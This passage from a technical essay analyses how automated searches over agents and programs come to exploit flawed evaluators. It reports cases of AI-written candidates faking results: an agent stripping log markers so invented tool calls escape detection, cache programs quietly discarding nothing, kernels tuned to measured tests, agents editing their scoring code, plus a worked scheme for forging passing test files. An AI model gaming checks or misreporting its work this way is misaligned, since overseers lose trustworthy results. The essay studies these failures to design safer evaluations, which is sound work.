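- Effectively independent candidates: the number of unrelated designs that would give the same chance of finding something rare.

The first three can differ widely within one search.

| Search | Scored | Kept | Rounds of feedback |
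|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search, ARC run | 25 | 25, plus the hand-designed agents | about 25 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 | about 41, plus the starting agent | up to 80 |
| Gallego's kernel searches | 10 to 15 | 1 | 10 to 15 |
| A single best-of-1,000 choice | 1,000 | 1 | none |

The archive matters because it shapes the candidates the search generates next. Keeping more candidates doesn't by itself change the winner, since among the same 1,000 scored programs, the same one comes first whether the search stored all of them or only the best so far.

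The number of effectively independent candidates is the hardest to estimate, partly because it depends on the kind of error. Suppose 1,000 candidates are all minor edits of ten designs. If a shortcut depends on the basic design, the search has had about ten chances to find one. But evaluator noise varies from run to run, so even 1,000 identical copies would give the search 1,000 chances of a lucky score.

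### Two ways to spend 1,000 evaluations

A search limited to 1,000 evaluations could draw 1,000 independent candidates and keep the best. By the best-of-n formula, that is 5.9 nats of selection pressure. It could instead draw 50 candidates, keep the best, have the proposer write 50 variations on it, and continue this way for 20 rounds in total. Each round adds log 50 − 49/50, or 2.93 nats, so the whole search can reach 59 nats.

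The two figures have different baselines. The 5.9 nats measure the divergence from a single random draw by the proposer. The 59 nats measure the divergence from a search that writes variations in the same way for 20 rounds but keeps one of the 50 at random each time. The divergences of successive rounds add up along a line of descent, and the final candidate's own divergence can't exceed their sum. It will often be smaller, because different lines of descent can produce the same program and tied scores weaken the selection in a round.

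The difference matters most for shortcuts that a search can build in steps. Suppose a shortcut needs three small changes to a program, and the proposer makes each one, independently, in one candidate out of 50. All three appear together in one candidate out of 125,000, so 1,000 independent draws have a 0.8% chance of producing the complete shortcut. If the search instead runs 20 rounds of 50 candidates, each starting from the previous round's winner, every round has at least a 64% chance of producing a missing change, and the search is almost certain to accumulate all three. This assumes that each change raises the score enough to win its round. If the first two changes don't raise the score by themselves, the rounds lose most of their advantage.

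Honest improvements accumulate in the same way, which is why designers use rounds of feedback in the first place.

### How much feedback a set of tests can support

Gallego proves two theorems about how far feedback can inflate a score. The first gives a safety margin. Suppose a search measures its candidates on N tests drawn at random from the intended range of use, and the proposer receives k bits of feedback in total, where one yes-or-no answer is one bit. Let R be the width of the score's range and β the accepted chance of being wrong. Then, with probability at least 1 − β, no candidate's measured score exceeds its average over all possible tests by more than

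$$r = R\,\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2+\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

With ten keep-or-reject decisions, three test configurations and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 1.33 times the score's range. No score can be off by more than its range, so a margin this wide is uninformative. The search would need about 530 test configurations to keep the margin within a tenth of the range, with the same number of decisions and the same confidence.

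The proof works by listing every candidate that the search could have produced. Before the tests are drawn, one can write down what the proposer would submit first, what it would submit next after a yes or a no, and so on. Each answer doubles the number of branches. Ten answers can lead to at most 1,023 different candidates, plus the starting program, and the theorem rounds this up to 2,048. A margin wide enough to cover all 2,048 at once also covers the few that the search actually reaches.

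When the designers fix all the candidates in advance, there is no tree, and the list contains only those candidates. The required number of tests then grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Ten decisions that each shape the next candidate therefore need about as many tests as one choice among 2,048 candidates fixed in advance.

| How the search chooses | Tests needed for a margin of a tenth of the range |
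|---|---|
| Best of 10 candidates fixed in advance | about 265 |
| Best of 1,000 fixed in advance | about 500 |
| Best of 1,000,000 fixed in advance | about 840 |
| 10 successive keep-or-reject decisions | about 530 |
| 20 rounds of best-of-50, revealing only which candidate won | about 4,100 |
| 1,000 successive keep-or-reject decisions | about 35,000 |
| 10 rounds that reveal three full-precision scores each | about 67,000 |

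Gallego gives the figures for ten keep-or-reject decisions and for full-precision scores, and the other rows follow from the same reasoning. The two ways of using 1,000 evaluations differ by a factor of about eight. The amount of detail in the feedback matters even more. The kernel searches returned full numerical results for each configuration, and at that level of detail the margin with three configurations is nearly 15 times the range.

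The margin covers only luck in the choice of tests, not evaluator flaws that affect all of them. The theorem also describes the worst case, so a search with too few tests may still produce accurate scores.

The second theorem shows that inflation on this scale can happen. It assumes that tests come from several equally common types, and that programs can recognize a test's type and perform better or worse depending on it, as the kernels with special-case code did. Suppose 48 tests come from 12 types. Each type appears four times on average, but the counts vary. The proposer sorts the types into six pairs. For each pair, it submits a program that does well on one type and badly on the other, and learns only whether the program scores at least as high as a neutral one. If it does, this suggests that the favoured type is the more common of the two in this set of tests.

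After six answers, the proposer writes a final program that does well on the more common type in each pair and badly on the rarer one. Over all possible tests, the gains and losses cancel exactly, so true quality hasn't changed. On these 48 tests, the gains exceed the losses because the more common type typically appears about two more times than the rarer one. If a program can raise or lower its result by 50 points on a 100-point scale, the theorem guarantees an average inflation of at least 3 points. Gallego's simulation produced an inflation of 14 points. In both theorems, the inflation grows with the square root of k/N, so four times as much feedback allows twice as much inflation.

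The theorem shows that a suitable proposer can always exploit the feedback if programs can recognize their tests. Gallego goes too far in describing this as a proof that gaming is inevitable, because a proposer that never writes code for particular types of test would not produce this inflation.

A program that names specific values, such as particular primes, gains little if the tests come from a large range in which no single value is likely to appear. Gallego compares holding out an encryption kernel's modulus, for which the standards offer only a handful of values, with holding out a problem size from about 100,000 possibilities. In an example with 2,048 tests and 64 comparisons, simulated inflation on the modulus is about 14% of the possible swing, while inflation on the size can't exceed 2%. This protection fails against programs that sort values into broad ranges, because a few ranges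 can cover 100,000 sizes as easily as ten.

### Larger pools of independent programs

*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) tested the effect of candidate count directly. The candidates were ordinary programs, written by the language model GLM-4.7, that look for short DNA patterns where certain proteins bind. The search scored them on synthetic data for 15 of these proteins. A held-out evaluation used real genomic sequences for 53 proteins, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

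Smith first had the model write each program without feedback from earlier ones. One set contained 114 programs written under a long prompt that prescribed steps of the scientific method. Another contained 83 written under a prompt without those steps. To simulate searches of different sizes, Smith repeatedly drew a pool of N programs from one set, picked the program with the highest search score and noted its held-out score.

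As the pools grew, the picked program's held-out score fell in the set of 114, but rose and then levelled off in the set of 83. A single program caused the fall. It had the highest search score of the 114, so it was picked from every pool that included it, but it performed badly on the real sequences. A pool of 15 different programs from the set of 114 includes it 13% of the time, and a pool of 60 includes it 53% of the time.

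This matches the earlier example of a rare design that always comes first, and here nobody planted it. The experiment also shows that selection alone can lower true quality, since no program had seen another program's score. But the decline depends on one program, so we can't use it to estimate how common such programs are. The difference between the two sets is also weak evidence about the prompts. If one program in 114 were defective in this way under either prompt, a set of 83 would still contain no such programs 48% of the time.

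Smith also ran searches with feedback, in ten versions that gave the model different instructions and information. Each version had ten runs, compared at 15 scored attempts each. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat the best of 15 independent programs written without the prescribed steps, even on the search score. Real searches can therefore apply much less pressure than the 59-nat figure allows.

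The most successful version showed the model only the problem, the evaluation interface, a baseline and its last attempt. Its runs reached a mean search score of 0.890, compared with 0.846 for the best of 15 independent programs. One run reached 0.999, while the highest search score among all the independent programs was about 0.87. The feedback raised the search score a good deal but did not improve the best result on the held-out real sequences, where the best program from this version scored 0.874 and the best independent program scored 0.876.

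That comparison has two weaknesses. It picks the best program on each side by its held-out score, which brings the winner's curse into the held-out evaluation too, and the independent programs came from different prompts. Changes within single runs avoid both problems. In the run with the study's highest search score, the held-out score rose from 0.816 early on to 0.844 in the middle, then fell to 0.699 near the end. Smith found the same pattern in three open program-evolution systems. Final programs with search scores near 1.0 scored 0.58 to 0.60 on the real sequences or returned no patterns, while programs from the middle of the runs scored roughly 0.83 to 0.87.

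However, restricting feedback can also lower search scores. In one pair of versions, replacing detailed results with a single number reduced the mean of the runs' top search scores from 0.861 to 0.823. Smith doesn't report a matching comparison of average held-out quality, so some of that drop may reflect less inflated scores rather than worse designs.

### Larger budgets in searches over agents

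*Agent-UCT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of searching over whole agents, each a workflow that calls a language model several times. One set of workflows solved grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and the other answered HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one document. At each of three budgets, the researchers took up to five workflows with the highest training scores, chose one using 300 validation questions, and tested it on 300 further questions.

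In some searches, a larger budget changed the validation winner and the new winner did worse on the test. Other searches improved.

| Search | Smallest budget | Middle budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow on GSM8K, seed 53 | 93.0% | 92.3% | 92.0% |
| AFlow on GSM8K, seed 37 | 92.3% | 93.0% | 94.0% |
| EEIPU on HotpotQA, seed 37 | 69.1% | 68.1% | 66.0% |
| LaMBO on HotpotQA, seed 53 | 64.1% | 65.1% | 69.2% |

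AFlow has a language model edit earlier workflows, while EEIPU and LaMBO use statistical models to choose what to try next. In the AFlow run with seed 53, as the number of workflows scored rose from 18 to 35 to 48, the winner's correct answers out of 300 fell from 279 to 277 to 276. A drop of three questions could easily be due to chance. The EEIPU decline is larger, but picking it out from many runs makes it look more important than it is.

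In seven of the 15 GSM8K searches, the test score was higher at the largest budget than at the smallest. It was lower in four and unchanged in four. Eight HotpotQA methods have results for each seed, and across those runs the score was higher in 24, lower in 8 and unchanged in 8. One of these methods drew workflows at random and used no feedback, and doubling its budget raised its average only from 67.1% to 67.2%. AFlow's average on the same task rose from 65.9% to 67.3%.

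So larger searches usually helped a little or made no difference, and the failures seem due more to chance than to shortcuts coming to dominate the search. This is unsurprising, since most searches scored a few dozen workflows and then checked the top scorers on new questions. But the same grader scored those questions, so they couldn't have exposed a flaw in the grader.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) examines whether a fixed budget is better spent on many candidates or on fewer, more carefully made ones. The task was to place 26 circles in a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. The paper compares OpenEvolve, which writes each candidate in a single model call, with the authors' own system, Vesper, in which a coding agent can run and debug its program before submitting it. Each system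 could use 40 million tokens. Vesper generated fewer programs with more thought behind each, and reached higher scores.

But scoring fewer candidates doesn't guarantee a lower risk. Ishibashi and colleagues also report that more capable models exploited the scoring function more often. A search that scores a tenth as many candidates but uses a model ten times as likely to write a shortcut has about the same chance of finding one.

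### How one inflated candidate can take over

Ishibashi and colleagues warn that in program evolution, a single shortcut with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread through the whole population. How quickly this could happen depends on the archive's rules.

The simplest search keeps only its best candidate. If that candidate relies on a shortcut, every later candidate descends from it until something scores higher. Gallego went back through three kernel searches and scored each successive best kernel on the held-out configuration. Speed on the measured and held-out configurations moved together until the best kernel included code tailored to the evaluator. After that, the search score kept rising, but the best kernel either performed worse than the starting kernel on the held-out configuration or gave wrong results.

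AFlow spreads its choice over as many as four parents. In the version that Li and colleagues used for HotpotQA, the K highest-scoring workflows are eligible, and workflow i becomes the next parent with probability

$$\Pr(i)=\frac{0.3}{K}+0.7\,\frac{e^{20F_i}}{\sum_j e^{20F_j}}$$

where F is the search score between 0 and 1. The first term gives every eligible workflow some chance, and the second strongly favours the leader. Suppose three honest workflows score 60% and a fourth has the same true quality but an inflated score.

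| Inflated score | Chance of becoming the next parent |
|---|---|
| 60% (no inflation) | 25% |
| 65% | 41% |
| 75% | 68% |
| 100% | 77% |

The 30% that AFlow reserves for an even split is shared only among the top four workflows, so it doesn't guarantee the honest ones a place. If every child of a workflow with a 100% score inherits the shortcut and that score, and the honest children don't improve on 60%, workflows with the shortcut fill all four places after about three and a half rounds on average. After that, no honest workflow can become a parent. This is a calculation from the published formula. The experiments by Li and colleagues measured accuracy and cost, not the spread of shortcuts.

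The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents slows such a takeover. If an agent using a shortcut scores 90%, three others score 50%, and none has children yet, the 90% agent becomes the next parent about 40% of the time, compared with 77% under AFlow's formula. Its weight halves once it has a working child. But a child that inherits the shortcut starts with full weight because it has no children, so there is about a 50% chance that the next draw picks one of the two. The agents without the shortcut stay in the archive, though their share of new children shrinks.

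Other searches credit a parent with its descendants' scores. In the tree search that Li and colleagues use, each new score counts towards the average of every expanded ancestor. The search favours branches with high averages but adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried. Suppose one branch averages 100% because of a shortcut and another averages 60% without one. If we ignore the method's adjustment for cost, the inflated branch would receive about 14 or 15 of the first 20 evaluations. Keeping only the best branch would favour it more strongly, giving it every evaluation.

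Averaging over descendants should work well against luck, because a workflow that scored highly by chance will have children with ordinary scores, which pull the branch's average back down. But children inherit shortcuts, so their scores are inflated too and the average stays high. The same rule that corrects for evaluator noise can therefore make the search favor branches that exploit an evaluator flaw even more strongly. This follows from the rule itself, and testing it would require planting a shortcut.

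### Islands and diverse archives

Many program searches divide their archive into islands, which are separate populations that evolve side by side. FunSearch periodically removes the worst-performing islands and restarts them from survivors, as Smith describes. Vesper and OpenEvolve instead copy high-scoring programs between islands at intervals. In the circle-packing experiments, both systems used five islands and a migration interval of 50.

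Islands should delay the spread of a shortcut more than prevent it. A shortcut that appears on one island can't immediately affect parent choice on the others, but migration and restarts both depend on search score. A shortcut with the highest score on its island is the first program to migrate, and islands without shortcuts will look like the worst performers at restart. Someone who inspects or separately tests the leading program from each island before it migrates could still compare the shortcut with programs that don't use it.

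Separate islands also tend to explore different designs, which increases the number of effectively independent candidates. This gives the search more chances to find both good designs and shortcuts.

AlphaEvolve combines islands with a method called MAP-Elites, according to Ishibashi and colleagues. Vesper uses islands without MAP-Elites. MAP-Elites sorts programs by chosen characteristics, such as length or speed, and keeps the best one of each kind. A legitimate program can then survive even if a shortcut of a different kind scores much higher. But a shortcut with a modestly inflated score can also survive this way. It might lose to better legitimate programs in an open ranking, but keep its place because it competes with few programs of its own kind. Later candidates can then copy it.

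An archive that keeps every program makes it possible to recover one that works better than the final result. In Smith's runs, programs from the middle of a search often did better on real sequences than the final ones. One run ended at 0.699, but its archive held an earlier version that scored 0.844. A search that kept only its current best would have lost that version. Identifying the better version requires a separate evaluation, because the archive's stored scores are the same ones that led the search to the worse program.

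An automatic rule for undoing changes has the same limitation. Ren and colleagues' history of self-improvement includes the success-story algorithm, a 1990s method that backtracked to undo a system's changes to its own policy, in order to enforce long-term gains in reward. Such a rule could keep a shortcut that raises reward over the long term.

Keeping every candidate also creates a risk when the proposer reads the archive, as it does in Meta Agent Search. The proposer could copy a shortcut from a stored candidate even if that candidate never becomes a parent. Hacks spread between models by example in a similar way in the experiments described earlier. Fixing the evaluator halfway through a search doesn't remove the flaw's influence unless the designers also rescore the archive, because old candidates keep the scores they earned from the flaw.

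Vesper tries to stop shortcuts from spreading by adding a second agent as a reviewer. After the evaluator scores a candidate, the reviewer reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Candidates it flags can't become parents. Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of shortcuts, with independent errors, and the proposer writes one shortcut in every 100 candidates. A search over 1,000 candidates would produce about ten shortcuts and still have a 63% chance of admitting at least one, the same as an unreviewed search over 100. In practice the errors probably aren't independent, since a reviewer that misreads one kind of trick is likely to misread it every time. Each copy that passes then becomes a possible parent for more.

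## How the size and reach of each change alter the risk

Searches also differ in mutation strength, which is how far a new candidate may differ from its parent. This covers both the size and the reach of a change. Size is how much of the program changes at once, and reach is which parts of the system the change can touch, such as the prompts, the whole scaffold, or the logs and scoring code that the evaluator relies on. Deleting just one line of a test script might make every candidate pass, while rewriting an agent's entire prompt can't alter the grader.

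### Size in text and size in behaviour

The number of edited lines is a poor guide to how much a program's behaviour changes. In *ELMER*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) measured behavioural change directly in a search over trading programs, by running each parent program and its child on the same market data and counting how often their trading signals differed. Changing a single comparison could alter nearly every action, while a long rewrite could alter none.

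In one experiment, a language model was trained to make changes of low, medium or high strength. The requested strength had a correlation of 0.82 with the change in behaviour. The correlation was only 0.02 for a version that saw the same three words but whose training didn't tie them to measured behaviour. Telling a proposer to make only small changes may therefore do little to limit their effect on behaviour.

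### A shortcut that needs three edits

Suppose an agent can get a perfect score by faking its test results, but only after three edits to its scaffold. The edits must create a results file, fill it with invented passes in the right format, and stop the real test run from overwriting it. As in the earlier example of a shortcut built in steps, assume that random changes supply each missing edit in one in 50 candidates. Also assume that the search works on one program at a time, scores are exact, and later changes never undo an edit the search has kept.

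| How the search changes the program | Average number of candidates if partial edits gain nothing | Average number if each edit raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| One random edit, kept only if the score rises | never succeeds | about 90 |
| One random edit, kept unless the score falls | about 90 | about 90 |
| Random rewrite, in which the three edits occur independently | 125,000 if kept only when the score rises | about 90 |
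| Language model that writes all three together in one candidate out of 100 | 100 | at most 100 |

The figure of 90 is the sum of three waits. The first edit to appear can be any of the three, so it takes about 17 candidates on average. The second takes another 25, and the last another 50.

If partial edits don't raise the score, the result depends on how the search treats ties. A search that requires a higher score discards the first edit and never reaches the second, but one that accepts equal scores can collect all three by chance. An archive that keeps low-scoring agents can have a similar effect. The lineage of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent included two drops in performance. Zhang and colleagues consider this tolerance an advantage because it lets the search get past temporary setbacks, but it would also let a half-finished shortcut survive.

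Keeping edits small offers almost no protection if each edit raises the score slightly. This could happen if the evaluator gave partial credit for producing a results file and more for formatting it correctly.

### Why a language model differs from random mutation

Random rewriting is slow in this example because it makes the three edits independently. A language model that infers that the evaluator only reads a results file is more likely to make all three together. At the assumed rate of one candidate in 100, the complete shortcut is 1,250 times as likely as it would be by chance. The model can also produce the shortcut when the intermediate steps don't raise the score.

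The rate of one in 100 is invented, but models showed the ability in Gallego's kernel searches, where they wrote special code for the configurations that the evaluator measured.

Limiting the size of each change could stop a model from writing a long shortcut in a single change. But this only works if the unfinished pieces don't raise the score and the search discards them. It also can't stop a shortcut short enough to fit in one change, like the nine-line file that passes every test in SWE-bench Verified.

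### More effective search towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao (2026) prove in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* that more effective search speeds up measured progress even when the evaluator has the wrong target. In their model, an agent's behaviour is the probability that it chooses the first of two actions. The best probability is p, but the evaluator rewards closeness to a different value, p̃.

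In each generation, the agent produces n variants of itself. Each variant closes a random share of the gap to p̃, from nothing up to a maximum of ρ. The evaluator picks the variant closest to p̃, and a learning step then closes a further share λ of the remaining gap. Each generation therefore multiplies the gap by

$$(1-\lambda)(1-\rho\,U^*)$$

where U* is the largest of n random draws between 0 and 1.

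According to the theorem, the agent's measured loss shrinks exactly as fast as it would if the target were correct. More variants or a larger ρ make it shrink faster. The agent's true loss settles at a positive value that depends only on p and p̃. Lo and Zhao describe ρ as a measure of how easy the problem is, but it also acts as a maximum step size, so it is the closest thing in the model to mutation strength.

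For example, suppose the agent starts at 0.40, the best value is 0.60 and the evaluator's target is 0.70, with ρ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1. With one variant per generation, the agent's average behaviour is 0.61 after three generations and 0.69 after ten. With ten variants, it reaches 0.69 after five generations. In both cases the agent improves until it passes 0.60 and then gets worse, while its measured performance keeps rising.

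More search can leave the agent better or worse off than when it started. At 0.70, its true loss is about 28% of the initial loss, so the flawed evaluator still helped. If the target were 0.30, the true loss would end at 2.4 times its initial value. The theorem covers both cases, which differ only in the position of the target.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Every variant moves towards the evaluator's target, so no change breaks the program or fails to make progress. The evaluator always identifies the closest variant. Behaviour varies along a single line, so there is no equivalent of a shortcut that gains nothing until its third edit. Under these assumptions, it isn't surprising that the agent ends up at the wrong target. The equality of the two rates is more useful, because it means a developer can't judge from the speed of measured progress whether the target is right.

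In this model, smaller steps delay the outcome but don't change it. If ρ is 0.1, search can close at most 10% of the gap in each generation, however many variants the agent produces. That gives people more time to notice the error.

Lo and Zhao also describe how the error can correct itself. If some agents in a population already behave optimally, and real outcomes decide which agents reproduce, the optimal agents eventually take over. In the example with a target of 0.70, the population's true loss would shrink by about 4% per generation in the long run, while the measured loss with one variant would shrink by about 56%. An agent search has no such correction unless results from real use influence which candidates survive.

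In Siper and colleagues' trading experiments, performance on the selection data and on held-out data also diverged. An extra stage of training made their mutation model search more efficiently. With this training, the final programs' mean Sharpe ratio, which compares a strategy's returns with their variability, rose from 1.12 to 1.44 on the data used for selection but went from 0.48 to 0.45 on later market data. The more efficient search also produced the highest individual score on the later data. Markets change over time, and nobody checked these programs for shortcuts, so this divergence isn't evidence of gaming.

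### Cache policies that discarded nothing

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut that needed only one tiny edit. As a language model reads a prompt, it stores data about each token, or piece of text, in the KV cache. Long prompts can take up a lot of memory, so the researchers searched for ordinary programs that decide which tokens to discard. The evaluator measured how well a model answered questions about long texts after a candidate program had trimmed its cache.

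Two of the four runs in one set of experiments produced programs that scored 95.6 when required to discard 88% of the tokens. The model scored 95.7 with its whole cache, so the researchers became suspicious and found that both programs discarded nothing. The proposer had deleted five characters, `[-k:]`, from the code that cut a reordered list of tokens down to the k most important. Without them, the programs returned the whole list, and the evaluator never checked its length. After the researchers restored the missing characters, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, while the best policy from the wider project scored 84.6.

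The selection code could be edited in those runs. For later runs, the researchers wrote a new starting program in which comments marked the scoring formula as the only part that could change, but the software that applied the edits never enforced those markers. At iteration 1,073 of one 1,500-iteration run, the leading program scored about 90.7 with a legitimate method, within about half a point of the project's best policy at that level of compression. At iteration 1,264, a program that scored about 96 took the lead. It had dropped the same five characters from the selection code.

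Rejecting edits outside the marked region would have stopped only the later of the two failures. Checking how many tokens each program kept would have stopped both, and Poudel and colleagues now treat a wrong count as an invalid result rather than a low score. They call these failures reward hacking, but they report no reasoning that would show a plan to cheat, and leaving out part of an expression is an ordinary programming mistake.

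### Removing the markers that exposed invented tool calls

In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, one descendant agent removed the evidence its evaluator needed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the agents, sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result when it hadn't used any tool. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed, though it had run none of them. Zhang and colleagues asked whether the search could find agents that avoided this problem.

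The scaffold added special markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the evaluator counted this as an invented tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for avoiding invented calls and, once it had done so, up to one more for using tools throughout, so the highest possible average was 2.0.

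Over 150 iterations, the best legitimate agent scored 1.67. Its predecessors had improved the logging and then tried several ways of dealing with invented tool calls, including deleting them from the output. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had replaced the markers that the check looked for with a different log format, despite an instruction not to change them. The check then found nothing to flag, although the model could still invent tool calls.

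A comment in the new code reads "Use structured format instead of text markers", which sounds like routine tidying. The instruction made clear that the markers mattered, but the comment doesn't show whether the agent knew that removing them would raise its score.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents. They report that gaming was more frequent when agents could see those functions, but give no rates. Hiding the functions didn't protect the markers, because they were in code the agent could edit. Any evaluator that relies on an agent's own log has this weakness, even if the agent can't access the scoring code.

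### When agents can edit the evaluation code

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested agents that could edit the code used to score them. Agents that weren't told to cheat tried to change the evaluation in about half of the episodes. Any edit to the evaluation script counted as an attempt, whatever its purpose. None succeeded when untouched code outside the agent's workspace computed the score. The rate may not apply more widely, because the experiments covered only three machine-learning tasks and two small models. It also combines two kinds of agent, so one could account for most of the attempts.

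Those agents worked on single tasks and weren't part of a search over designs. If candidates in a search made such edits as often, the search would almost certainly find one whose edit raised its score, since only one has to succeed. Putting the scoring code where candidates can't edit it would stop this kind of tampering, but it wouldn't fix a missing output check like the one in the cache experiments.

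### Do small changes protect a search?

The argument for small changes is that they keep candidates similar. The search then has fewer effectively independent candidates, and so fewer chances to find either a shortcut or a better design.

Language models may stay close to their starting point even without a limit. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) tested 50 prompts for modifying programs, each from three starting programs, giving 150 chains. Over 300 steps, 71% of the chains visited fewer than 100 different programs, and 87% visited fewer than 20 different program structures. Traditional random mutation returned far less often to programs it had already visited. This suggests a long search may explore less than its number of candidates implies, although other proposers and prompts might behave differently.

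The cache experiments suggest that small changes can hold back improvements more than they hold back shortcuts. Five runs of 500 iterations began with the project's original scoring program. None found any of the three features that made the best policy work, even though the interface documented them, but two found the five-character shortcut. The shortcut was one deletion away from the original program, while the best policy required a different set of features. Small changes favour whichever is closer, and shortcuts may be very close when the evaluator is carelessly designed.

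Limiting reach seems more promising, because it can block a shortcut without making useful changes smaller. When Poudel and colleagues narrowed the editable region to the scoring formula and put the missing feature names where the model could see them, a 500-iteration run used one of those features and scored 90.1. That was a single run, and the visible names probably helped more than the narrower region, but the restriction didn't prevent a large improvement. Limiting reach can still rule out good designs if the protected code needs improving, as the selection code might have here.

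### An experiment that would settle the question

No published experiment seems to vary mutation strength while measuring how often a search exploits its evaluator. The closest evidence comes from the cache searches, which ran at different sampling temperatures. A higher temperature makes a model's choice of words more random. In the four varied runs, the shortcut appeared at temperatures of 0.9 and 1.0 but not at 0.7 or 1.2. It also appeared in the longer run at 0.5. These runs differed in other settings too, and there was only one at each temperature. Temperature isn't a direct measure of mutation strength, since a less random model can still make a large change.

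A better test would vary size and reach separately and keep the proposer, starting agent and number of candidates the same. One group of searches could change only a few lines per candidate, another a whole component, and a third the entire scaffold. Within each group, some searches could edit only the agent's working code, while others could also edit its logs or a copy of the scoring code. The researchers would measure how much each candidate's behaviour changed, because line counts and instructions can be misleading.

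The evaluator would contain planted flaws of known difficulty. Exploiting the first would take one edit, exploiting the second would take three edits that raise the score only once all are made, and exploiting the third would take three edits that each raise the score. A separate strict grader would record true quality, and its results would never be fed back into the search. In some searches, the proposer would get no information about the evaluator, to show how much of the gaming depends on the model working out what earns points.

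The main results would be the share of searches whose winner used a shortcut and the true quality of the winners. If small changes reduced shortcuts and genuine gains by the same proportion, they would only slow the search. They would be a safeguard only if they led to fewer shortcuts among searches that reached the same true quality.

Such a test would need about 39 searches per group to have the usual 80% chance of telling a 20% rate of shortcut winners from a 50% rate. One Darwin Gödel Machine run on SWE-bench cost $22,000, so 39 runs would cost about $860,000 per group. On Polyglot, scoring an agent on 60 tasks cost about $5, so scoring 80 candidates in each of 39 searches would cost about $16,000 per group, plus the cost of writing the candidates.

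## How evaluator noise changes the risk

Evaluator noise inflates the winner's score through the winner's curse derived earlier. It also makes small differences between candidates hard for a search to detect. This favours shortcuts, because a shortcut can raise a score by much more than a typical genuine improvement does.

### What a noisy score can detect

Suppose a search compares each new candidate with the best one so far and keeps whichever scores higher. If the noise in each score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 4.5 × √2, or about 6.4 points. A candidate that is truly 3.4 points better then wins about 70% of the time, while one that gains 17.6 points from a shortcut wins over 99% of the time. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, both almost always win.

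The gap is wider when many candidates compete. The last column below gives the chance that the candidate ranks first against 29 others that are each as good as the incumbent.

| Candidate's advantage | Noise per score | Beats the incumbent | Ranks first of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gain of 3.4 points | 4.5 points | 70% | 13% |
| Shortcut worth 17.6 points | 4.5 points | over 99% | 95% |
| Real gain of 3.4 points | 1 point | 99% | 89% |
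| Shortcut worth 17.6 points | 1 point | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

This illustration combines figures from different benchmarks. The 4.5 points is the highest noise measured on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The 3.4 points is the median lead of new agent-search methods over their strongest competitors in published results. The 17.6 points is the median gain on a group of benchmarks with flawed evaluations, which didn't include Terminal-Bench.

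### A large study of agent searches

All of these figures come from *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that agent searches usually stall because noisy scores can't identify the better candidates, even though proposers write them. It defines an evaluation's resolution as the smallest true improvement that the evaluation can reliably distinguish from noise.

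The study covers seven search methods, six models and 1,030 independent search runs on four benchmarks. Four of the methods change text that the agent reads, such as its prompt or its notes from earlier tasks, and three change the scaffold. The researchers evaluated each final agent 8 or 16 times to separate evaluator noise from real differences between agents produced by repeated runs of the same method. The noise had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 3.7 points on three benchmarks and up to 4.5 on Terminal-Bench. The final agents' true quality varied by as much as 12.3 points between runs of the same method.

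Evaluator noise makes it hard to tell which search method is best. On Terminal-Bench, researchers would need about 23 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3.4 points. A single run of each of the four text methods identified the best one 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

To find out whether proposers write better candidates at all, Zeng and colleagues had a model write 100 skills, which are short documents of advice for the agent. They tested each skill 16 times on each of ten Terminal-Bench tasks that the proposer hadn't seen. The best skill succeeded in 57.5% of attempts, compared with an average of 49.2%. Luck could explain this lead, since the standard error for 160 attempts is up to 4 points, and the best of 100 identical skills could therefore score as much as 10 points above average.

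A comparison with simulated pools of identical skills is more convincing. When each task could use its own best skill, the estimated success rate was 61.8% for the real pool and 58.4% for the simulated ones, so the proposer had written some real but modest improvements.

### Selection close to chance

A further test measured how often common selection rules found the better candidates in a second pool of 100 skills, using 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. A rule that used one attempt per skill picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time. The rules from two published methods used two attempts and did so 48.6% of the time. Language models that judged the transcripts were right 45.4% to 49.0% of the time.

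Enlarging the pool from 1 to 100 skills also barely changed the quality of the selected skill under any of the rules. Selecting by true quality would have matched the best of these rules with a pool of fewer than five skills.

This was a hard test because one pass or fail on a task gives very little information. If one skill succeeds 50% of the time and another 60%, comparing one attempt from each and breaking ties at random identifies the better skill only 55% of the time. Results near 50% are therefore unsurprising. A search that scores each candidate on dozens of tasks should do somewhat better.

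Zeng and colleagues re-evaluated every candidate kept from repeated runs of two search methods: GEPA, which rewrites prompts, and SkillOpt-Lite, which edits a skill document. They used the same 18 validation tasks as the searches, but with eight attempts per task instead of one. Scores had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points during the searches, but on re-evaluation the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. Since the tasks were the same, the apparent gains came from luck in the individual attempts.

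*Feedback Over Form* (2026) reports a smaller drop in an evolutionary search over pipelines of small language models that write code. Scores fell by 5% to 7% when the researchers averaged five runs instead of using one. The pipeline with the best average didn't come from the search with the highest single-run score.

### Large gains from one sentence

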